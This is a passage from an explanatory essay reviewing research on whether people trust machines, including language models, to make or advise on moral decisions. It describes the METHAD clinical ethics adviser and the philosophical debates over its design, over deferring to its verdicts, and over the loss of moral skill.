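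Giving the machine apparent feelings had much less effect. Some participants heard HealthComp claim to have emotions in an expressive voice, and others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version raised its average score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but approval was 2.43 against 2.29, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that a machine with apparent emotions unsettled people, which cancelled out any benefit. But 1.95 is still a low score, and most listeners evidently didn't believe that HealthComp felt much, so the experiment can't show how they would treat a machine they thought had real feelings.

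The effect of expertise depended on how the researchers presented it. When people had to choose between the doctor and the machine, and both had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75, making the doctor five times as likely to fail, 72 per cent chose the machine and 28 per cent chose the doctor.

Other participants saw only one decider. They read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, and then rated either a doctor or a machine with a success rate of 75 or 95 per cent. A higher success rate made no reliable difference to the ratings. An average doctor (75 per cent) scored 2.94 and an expert machine (95 per cent) scored 2.63. Participants had enough information to see that the machine was better, but apparently gave it little weight when they did not have to choose between the two.

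### Why people trust someone who refuses

People's distrust also depends on what a decider recommends. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found in 2016 that participants rated someone who refused to push the stranger off the footbridge as more trustworthy than someone who would push him. Participants also trusted the refuser more with money in a trust game, where a player can hand money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to give back. Handing over money pays only if the partner is likely to return a fair share.

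Several other research groups have found the same preference, and it appeared again in a study of 23,000 people in 22 countries. Exceptions include dilemmas like the switch case.

One explanation is that people treat moral judgements as clues about who would make a good partner. Suppose you are hiding from soldiers in a cellar with your baby and can choose who hides with you. One person would never smother a crying baby, while another would do it if that saved enough people. You might admire the second person's reasoning but still prefer the first, because you can rely on that person to protect your child no matter how many other lives are at stake.

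A refusal could make someone seem reliable in two ways. It may show that they care about other people as individuals, or it may simply make their behaviour easier to predict. There is some evidence for each:

- People distrusted someone who accepted the sacrifice less if that person said the decision had been very difficult, which suggests concern for the victim.
- Other researchers found that people reject sacrifices strategically when they want to appear warm and moral.
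- In one of the 2016 studies, people trusted someone who would break a moral rule out of respect for another person's wishes more than someone who always followed rules. Predictability alone can't explain this.
- But in a 2021 study by Turpin and colleagues, the preference for refusers disappeared when the researchers made the people who accepted sacrifices seem more predictable.

The preference also depends on the job. People who put the general good ahead of their friends and family seem like worse friends but better political leaders. In the 22-country study, participants put more trust in leaders who wanted to send medicine wherever it would do the most good, but less in leaders who accepted harming some people to benefit others. A transplant service is closer to a political leader than to a friend, so its patients may have less reason to want its loyalty, but they still have reason to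 want assurance that it won't use them for somebody else's benefit.

The partner hypothesis could support another debunking argument. If people refuse to push the stranger partly because refusing makes them look good, their refusal is weaker evidence that pushing him is wrong. But being firmly unwilling to use other people may be what makes someone a reliable partner. In that case, the trust that refusers earn doesn't count against their judgement. It doesn't show that the judgement is correct either, because a reliable partner can still make the wrong decision about five strangers.

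### Advice from humans and machines

Myers and Everett studied both who gives the advice and what the advice is. They ran four preregistered studies with a total of 2,604 people in Britain. In the first two, participants read dilemmas, gave their own answers, and then saw a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI adviser. The reasons given for each recommendation were the same whichever adviser it came from. Some recommendations appealed to the greater good, and others to a duty not to kill or a duty to help people close to one.

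People trusted the AI adviser less than a human one, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame someone more for following its advice. Their average trust in it was still above the middle of the scale, so aversion in this setting was more a preference for humans than an outright rejection of machines.

Both human and AI advisers lost trust when they recommended killing one person as a means of saving others. Some of this loss came from disagreement, since people trust advisers who share their views. But some loss of trust remained after the researchers controlled for each participant's own answer, and in the second study it was larger for human advisers than for AI. Myers and Everett suggest that AI could therefore be useful for raising options that a human adviser would not mention for fear of seeming callous.

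When people agreed with a human adviser's recommendation, they expected to agree with that person again, but they were less inclined to expect this after agreeing with the AI adviser.

The last two studies tested whether people distrust AI because they think it is erratic. Participants saw how several unlabelled advisers responded when a dilemma changed. In the larger study's dilemma, a gunman tells an employee called James to kill a colleague, or a bomb will kill the other five. One version replaced James with a woman called Julie, and another raised the number at risk to 1,000.

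| Adviser | James, to save 5 | Julie, to save 5 | James, to save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | Don't kill | Don't kill | Don't kill |
| Always accepts | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Responds to the numbers | Don't kill | Don't kill | Kill |
| Responds to the name | Don't kill | Kill | Don't kill |

People most trusted the adviser who always refused the sacrifice and least trusted the one who responded to the name. They most often picked the adviser who always accepted the sacrifice as the likely AI, and the one who always refused as the likely human. So they seem to expect a machine to be rigidly utilitarian, at least when choosing among these four advisers.

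Participants agreed with the adviser whose answer depended on the number of lives at stake about as much as with the one who always refused, but they placed more trust in the one who always refused. They apparently trusted an adviser more for never changing its answer, although changing it wasn't morally inconsistent if 995 extra lives are relevant, as many people would say they are. This makes trust a problematic guide to good design, because a developer who trained a model to be as trusted as possible could end up with one that ignored the death toll.

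### Guessing whether a machine wrote the answer

In these experiments, people knew or could guess what kind of adviser they were judging. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) instead hid the source and asked people to identify it. The researchers collected answers and written reasons for 60 of Greene's scenarios from 30 people and from two old versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Then 153 new participants each read about 45 of these answers and said whether a human or a machine had written each one and whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct identification.

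Participants identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time in the set that included davinci-002 and 71 per cent of the time with the more advanced davinci-003. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. They seemed to look for long answers, few typing errors and little use of "I".

Across both sets, people agreed less with answers that they believed a machine had written. Yet in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, they agreed more with the answers that a machine actually had written. These findings can both be true, as some invented figures show:

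| Actual author | People guess "human" | People guess "machine" | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (100 answers) | Agree with 50 of 70 | Agree with 10 of 30 | 60% |
| Machine (100 answers) | Agree with 36 of 40 | Agree with 34 of 60 | 70% |

In this example, people guess right 65 per cent of the time. They agree with more of the machine's answers than the humans', but they agree with 86 of the 110 answers they attribute to humans (78 per cent) and only 44 of the 90 they attribute to machines (49 per cent).

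Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, in which people like a machine's moral reasoning but deny that a machine produced it. But participants formed their own beliefs about who wrote each answer, so someone who thought an answer was cold or wrong may have concluded for that reason that a machine wrote it. This explanation fits the finding that people disagreed with answers that used words such as "save" and "lives" and, in some of the tests, took those words as signs of a machine. Myers and Everett provide better evidence of bias because they randomly assigned the label each participant saw.

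The two parts of the paradox in personal dilemmas also came from different sets of answers. Participants clearly preferred the machine's actual answers only with davinci-003, and clearly agreed less with answers they attributed to a machine only with davinci-002. Another 77 people read davinci-002's answers after GPT-3.5 had shortened them and added typing errors. They showed no preference between the actual human and machine answers but still agreed less with answers they attributed to a machine.

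Garcia and colleagues did not preregister their study, and they collected the data in early 2024 with models that were already old. Newer models may be harder to detect or more persuasive. But the study shows that people can be wrong about how AI models make moral judgments. Participants treated talk of costs and benefits as a sign of AI, although neither model was more utilitarian than the human participants, and davinci-003 was less utilitarian in personal dilemmas.

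Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a Wharton School study in which people felt more positively about ethical advice from AI once they saw how good it could be. This fits Bigman and Gray's finding that people accept a better machine when they can compare it directly with a doctor. But readers of ethical advice have no success rate to check, so they can judge only whether the advice seems good. The advice can also change their own opinions, which would make it seem better still.

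### Is the aversion a prejudice?

If people reject good decisions merely because a machine made them, the sensible response is to correct that prejudice. Several findings support the view that they do. People trusted the same recommendation less when it was labelled as coming from an AI. They gave little credit to a machine with a 95 per cent success rate when they judged it by itself. The Wharton study suggests that some of the aversion fades with experience, as we would expect of a prejudice based on ignorance.

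But some differences in trust are fair. A person who gives one sensible answer about a dilemma is probably drawing on a lifetime of ordinary moral experience, while a language model that gives the same answer might reverse it if someone asks the question the other way round. It may therefore be reasonable to expect the machine's next answer to be worse. That expectation is harder to defend when the machine's record is known, as it was for HealthComp. People who still chose the doctor, with a 75 per cent success rate, were accepting 20 more failures in every 100 operations, and they needed some reason other than reliability.

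### What people can know about machine minds

One such reason might be that machines lack something a moral decision requires. Purves and colleagues made this argument about weapons, and Susienka made a similar one about judges. The ratings of mind suggest that many ordinary people share this concern, and the Colonel Jones experiment shows that they apply it to humans too.

However, the experiments are evidence about what people believe, and participants had no special knowledge of how computers work. Their agreement that a machine can't feel fear doesn't show that they are right, or that a decider needs to feel fear. Feeling might improve a decision by drawing attention to what a patient stands to lose, as Railton's account suggests, or people might simply like to see it in a doctor. Approval ratings can't distinguish these possibilities, because someone who held either view would give Dr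 Jones the higher score.

The ratings are useful in a more limited way, because they identify a claim that philosophers can debate and researchers can sometimes test. If feeling helps people notice morally relevant facts, a machine without feeling should miss some of them, and researchers can look for such cases. If the claim is instead that the person affected deserves a decider who understands suffering, it needs a moral argument, however many people agree with it.

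### Whether people must accept who decides

Aversion might also matter whatever its cause. An authority is legitimate if it has the right to decide and not merely the power, and many people think that this depends on the acceptance of those it governs. The argument would run:

1. Courts and public hospitals make decisions about people who usually can't go elsewhere.
2. They may use this power only through deciders that the public accepts.
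3. The public does not accept machines as final deciders in matters of life and liberty.
4. So machines should not have the final say in these matters, even if they would decide better and the public's reasons are mistaken.

This argument fits the finding that people are averse to machine deciders even when the outcome is good, since people evidently care who decides as well as what happens. It also fits the popularity of a doctor who takes a machine's advice but keeps the final decision. The community representatives on the parole committee may have mattered for the same reason.

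The claim about what the public accepts is less well supported. Bonnefon and colleagues' test for public opinion requires, among other things, that it stay consistent when researchers ask in different ways. Aversion to a machine that is no better than a doctor might meet this requirement, since only 7 per cent chose such a machine. Aversion to a clearly better machine does not, because most people chose that machine when they saw the two success rates side by side. Participants also rated imaginary deciders that nobody had voted for or explained to them, and that they had no way to challenge. They might respond differently to a machine that a legislature had approved after a public debate.

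Requiring public acceptance is also too strong if it never matters why the public feels as it does. Large majorities once objected to women serving as judges, and that did not make it right to exclude them. Unlike those women, HealthComp itself is probably not wronged by being excluded, but excluding it could still wrong patients who would have done better with it, especially if they wanted it to decide.

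Public aversion is therefore a reason to ask people before giving a machine authority over them, and to let patients choose a human when the choice affects only themselves, but it doesn't rule out machines permanently. On a shared list such as Britain's liver scheme, one patient's choice affects the others, so people need a say in the rule itself. The charities that objected to that scheme had lived with a score for years and wanted a better one that they could challenge.

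## A clinical ethics program: advice in place of decision

Most people in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted a doctor to decide about the injured boy's operation after hearing a machine's recommendation. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor), a Munich team's program that gives such recommendations for ethical conflicts in hospitals, such as whether to continue a treatment that a child's parents want to stop. Hospitals usually refer these conflicts to a clinical ethics committee. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, Lukas Meier says the team did not aim to build a product to replace human decisions.

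### Principles instead of a theory

The team first had to choose a moral basis. Centuries of argument have not settled whether consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they come from) is right, and Meier and colleagues thought none of the three gave enough guidance on actual cases. They chose four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979: benefit the patient, avoid harming them, respect their choices (autonomy) and distribute care fairly (justice).

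Like one of Ross's duties, each principle can give way to a weightier one. People who disagree about why harm is wrong can still agree that it matters. The same principles also apply to many kinds of case, which makes them easier to turn into numbers. But they have no preset weights. Ross left the weighing to judgement, whereas METHAD learns it from examples.

The team left out justice because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute care fairly. METHAD therefore assesses one patient at a time and could not determine which of two patients should get the only ventilator.

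Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues argue in *Automating Justice* (2022) that any algorithm that ignores justice is unethical, because inequality already affects the cases it will judge. Suppose a man would have a poor quality of life after an operation only because he can't afford care at home. METHAD would count that poor quality of life as a reason against operating. Meier and colleagues explained that they left justice out because including it would have required political assumptions. This is a fair defence of a prototype, but it would not justify a hospital in using the program to advise on that man's case.

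### What the user enters

METHAD takes 20 pieces of information as input. Some describe the patient's present health and what would happen without the treatment. Others describe how much the treatment might lengthen, shorten, improve or worsen the patient's life, and how likely each effect is. The patient can use a slider to show whether they care more about the length or the quality of their life, and can say how much risk they will accept.

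The program also asks whether the patient is an adult and, on a four-level scale, how capable they are of making the decision. If the patient lacks full capacity, it asks how well any written instructions fit the situation and how well a relative or other representative knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, METHAD is supposed to rely on the expected benefits and harms alone.

*Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) objects that many of these numbers are subjective, so the recommendation depends on who enters them. Meier and colleagues themselves note that people without a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. A nurse who makes this mistake will give METHAD a number that is too low, and the program cannot check it. A language model could take a description in ordinary words instead. Meier's *Large Language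 Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* compared METHAD with ChatGPT and concluded that an ideal adviser would combine features of both.

### One case, from input to output

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of nodes joined by weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, some for principles, and one for the recommendation. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of their connections and adds up the results. An S-shaped function then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which the node passes on. This repeats until the numbers settle. The recommendation node's final value ranges from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour.

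In one of the team's examples, a competent patient refuses a treatment that would save her life. The user enters a very large benefit, minimal risks, full capacity and the refusal. METHAD's recommendation at first rises sharply toward treatment because the benefit is so large, then falls as the refusal takes effect. The final recommendation is that doctors not treat her.

A simplified version with invented weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the node for benefit has a value of 0.95, its connection to the recommendation has a weight of 3, and the S-shaped function is f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The recommendation is then

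f(3 × 0.95) = f(2.85) ≈ 0.95.

The refusal arrives one step later, because it has to pass through the node for autonomy. If that node also has a value of 0.95, and its connection has a weight of −5, the recommendation becomes

f(2.85 − 5 × 0.95) = f(−1.9) ≈ 0.13.

With a weight of −3, the benefit and the refusal would cancel out and leave a recommendation of exactly 0.5. The team counted 0.5 or higher as approval, so METHAD would advise doctors to treat the patient against her will.

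The real program made this kind of mistake in early tests. When competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, its recommendations were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Many of its training cases had paired a large benefit and few side effects with treatment. The team corrected this by adding more cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor.

Coin and Dubljević think METHAD is biased towards intervention, partly because its scale has no neutral point. A result of exactly 0.5 will be rare, so the lack of a neutral point matters little by itself. They also object that the program counts consequences twice, as benefits and as harms, and gives too little weight to duties and character. The early mistakes fit the objection about duties. But harms count against treatment, so including them separately should not favour intervention.

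Their own model scores the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, and assigns zero to anything unknown. At first, they would let a machine decide only when all three scores point the same way. This rule is cautious, but it leaves nearly every real dilemma to people.

### Sixty-nine cases

To train METHAD, the team needed cases with answers. It rejected court judgments, because what is legal isn't always ethical, and public surveys, because real cases contain too much detail for a survey. It used 69 cases from published collections. When a collection gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach.

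A genetic algorithm then found the weights. It started with random sets of weights and kept the ones whose recommendations came closest to the ethicists' answers. It combined these into new sets, made occasional random changes, and repeated the process until the results stopped improving.

The researchers trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits. It agreed with the ethicists on 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the new ones.

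| Type of case | Number | Agreement on training cases | Agreement on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
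| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

Tossing a coin would produce about 50 per cent agreement. The drop from 92 to 75 per cent is unsurprising, since each split left about 46 cases for setting 54 connection weights. Meier and colleagues say METHAD would need hundreds more cases.

### Why agreement is a weak test

In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) compare METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer. Those programs can outperform radiologists because later tests reveal which patients had cancer, including some whom the radiologists missed. No later test reveals whether an ethics committee was right. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues conclude that a program trained on committees' verdicts can at best match the committees.

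This is a little too strong. Lewis Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they imitated, and a program trained on many committees might also avoid the errors of any single one, as Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept. But Goldberg could check his formulas against correct diagnoses. A hospital would have no such check on its program, and a mistake that most committees share would become part of it.

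The cases were also fairly easy. The project uses situations with a "common understanding" of which solutions are permissible, according to *METHAD*, a page from IEAI, the Munich institute that funded the work. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues contrast these with the case of Charlie Gard, a British baby whose doctors and parents had to consider whether a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life was worth three months of painful intensive care. The trade-offs that settle easy cases may not be right for his.

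Another weakness is that the same team turned the cases into numbers and supplied some of the answers. Someone who already thinks a treatment is pointless may enter a lower chance of benefit, so the inputs partly reflect that person's opinion about what to do. Researchers could prevent this by having one group enter the facts and another independently decide what should happen.

METHAD may be more useful for making reasons explicit. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues imagine a committee that rejects its recommendation because the program gave too little weight to the patient's welfare. The committee would then know exactly where it disagreed, and could explain to the patient why welfare mattered more in this case. This would help even if METHAD were often wrong.

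### An adviser with the user's own values

METHAD takes its weights from other people's decisions. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an adviser that would tailor its advice to its user. It would monitor conditions that affect the user's judgement, point out their biases and suggest what to do. Giubilini and Savulescu, in *The artificial moral advisor*, based a similar proposal on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is fully informed, impartial, unemotional and consistent. Their adviser would also be impartial, unemotional and consistent, but would start from the user's own principles.

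Suppose a surgeon believes that time on the waiting list should matter more than age. At 3 a.m. she is about to give a kidney to the younger of two patients, although the older one has waited longer. The adviser could tell her that this conflicts with her own view. It could do so without anyone having to agree on one correct morality. Savulescu and Maslen think this would make the surgeon more autonomous, because she would act on her values rather than out of tiredness.

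However, the adviser would have to learn the surgeon's values from her choices, and people's choices between kidney patients can change from day to day. An adviser trained on her choices on Monday might therefore give different advice from one trained on her choices on Friday. Even if each surgeon got consistent advice, a patient's chances would still depend on who was on duty. A surgeon with bad values would also apply them more reliably.

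Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, objects that such an adviser would lack the normative force to guide anyone's behaviour. He would prefer a machine that presents arguments from theories such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, which could persuade a user to change her principles. *AI Moral Enhancement* criticises the more ambitious idea of an oracle that delivers right answers. That idea assumes we already know many things we are still trying to work out.

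### Does advice leave the decision with the doctor?

*Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* argues that the common defense of these programs, that they only advise, is less reassuring than it sounds. If staff give the advice enough authority to be useful, they won't be able to stop it when it is wrong, but if they are free to ignore it, it may make no difference. Advice can also fail to make a difference in practice, as when judges overrode risk scores.

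But advice can also be a reason to think again. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 out of 100 cases and a program in 75, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.25 = 5 per cent. When they agree, they are right 60 times out of 65, or 92 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the doctor is right only 20 times out of 35, or 57 per cent. She would do worse overall if she always followed the program, but she can treat each disagreement as a sign that the case needs more thought.

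This works only if the doctor makes up her mind before she sees the recommendation. Otherwise, her decision and the recommendation may match only because she followed it. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn of this kind of anchoring, in which people base later judgements on the first piece of evidence they see, however weak it is.

A program that advises doctors could also replace their human advisers. The bioethicist Craig Klugman told Relias Media that small hospitals might buy software instead of employing an ethicist. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, he adds that an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has written a note in the patient's chart. A doctor who dislikes being challenged might therefore prefer the algorithm.

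Aurelia Sauerbrei, Nina Hallowell and Angeliki Kerasidou thought the Munich team had never shown why anyone needed METHAD. They called it a case of "technical sweetness", meaning that the pleasure of solving a technical problem had taken the place of asking whether to solve it. In the original article, Meier and colleagues had suggested using such programs to train students, to guide families informally in minor cases, and perhaps one day to make decisions in emergencies that overwhelm the staff. Rahimzadeh and colleagues doubt that machines should replace people even in such emergencies. According to PhilArchive's summary of their reply, Meier and colleagues treated criticisms of METHAD's design separately from the question of whether hospitals should use such programs. They have said they don't intend METHAD to work unsupervised in the foreseeable future.

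### Experiments on moral advice

In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl published an experiment on whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice. They had asked an early version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who then judged either the switch or the footbridge dilemma. They told some participants that the answer came from a chatbot and others that it came from a human moral adviser.

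People's judgements moved towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without reading it. The judgements they said they would have made on their own also leaned towards that answer. The researchers had assigned the answers at random, so prior agreement can't explain this.

The model is long out of date, but the result concerns how people respond to advice. In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers found that people followed advice without reasons about as readily as advice with reasons, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human. They suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. This counts against Klincewicz's proposal and the hope that METHAD's visible weights will encourage people to examine its reasoning, since people may accept the verdict without considering the reasons.

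People don't follow every kind of advice, however. Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues gave 1,572 people a task in which they could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty led to more lying, but advice that encouraged honesty had no clear effect. The results were about the same whether a person or a language model had written the advice, and whether or not participants knew which. People may be most open to advice that lets them do what they already want. If so, the distrust of utilitarian advisers that Myers and Everett found may not keep a doctor who wants a utilitarian answer from accepting one.

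All these participants faced imaginary dilemmas or had only small sums of money at stake. A doctor responsible for a real patient might think harder about the advice, but might also be more relieved to have it.

### Accepting a verdict without understanding it

Some philosophers think something is wrong with accepting a moral verdict on trust, even if the verdict is right. Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a reliable friend, who says it is, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or work out what to think about a similar case. If she gives up meat, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right. Robert Howell (2014) made a similar point with an imaginary app called Google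 Morals, which answers any moral question. He thinks that someone who relies on it may have correct beliefs that are unconnected to their feelings, their character and their other beliefs.

David Enoch (2014) defends deference by pointing to the people a mistake would harm. Suppose a doctor would make the right decision for 70 out of 100 patients by herself, and for 90 if she followed an adviser. If she uses her own judgement anyway, she wrongs 20 more patients to understand her decisions better, which Enoch thinks would be self-indulgent. Paulina Sliwa (2012) notes that people ask friends for moral advice all the time and nobody finds it strange.

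Enoch's argument seems right when the doctor has good evidence that the adviser is more reliable. But she can hardly get that evidence about METHAD. Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we have no similar way to check a moral expert. Agreement with ethicists on easy cases doesn't provide one.

Deferring to METHAD would also be an unusually pure form of moral deference. A doctor who follows a colleague's advice often relies on the colleague's knowledge of facts, such as how patients with this disease usually do. With METHAD, the user enters all the facts and the program only weighs them. Hills thinks people should understand that weighing for themselves.

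A doctor also needs to explain the decision. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues think a good decision in clinical ethics must be accurate and come with reasons the doctor can give the patient. A doctor who could say only that the program's answer was 0.13 would not meet this standard. But if the doctor used the program to find the decisive consideration and came to agree with it, they would no longer be merely deferring to the program.

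### Loss of moral skill

Relying on an adviser might also make people worse at judging without it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral judgement is a skill people acquire through practice, and that they could lose it if machines took away their chances to practise. If Railton is right that experience trains people's feelings, a nurse who has spent years entering numbers into a program may have less well-trained feelings to rely on.

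Evidence about moral skill is scarce, so the case rests mostly on evidence about other skills. A 2025 study looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. The AI wasn't assigned at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop. But the result suggests that even experts can lose a skill fairly quickly.

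Loss of moral skill would be harder to notice than loss of skill at colonoscopy. A colonoscopy either finds a growth or doesn't, but a doctor whose moral judgement had declined might still agree with her adviser every time. The hospital would discover the decline only when it most needed her judgement, because the adviser had failed or could not handle a case.

How an adviser helps may matter as much as whether people use one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints but not answers. They also did much better in practice, and they scored about the same in the exam as students who had worked alone.

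The result may not carry over to ethics, because mathematics has answers that teachers can mark. Still, it supports using METHAD as its designers suggested for medical students. A student could decide a case and write down her reasons before seeing the program's recommendation. She could then change one input at a time, such as the patient's capacity, and defend her verdict whenever the recommendation changed but her verdict did not.
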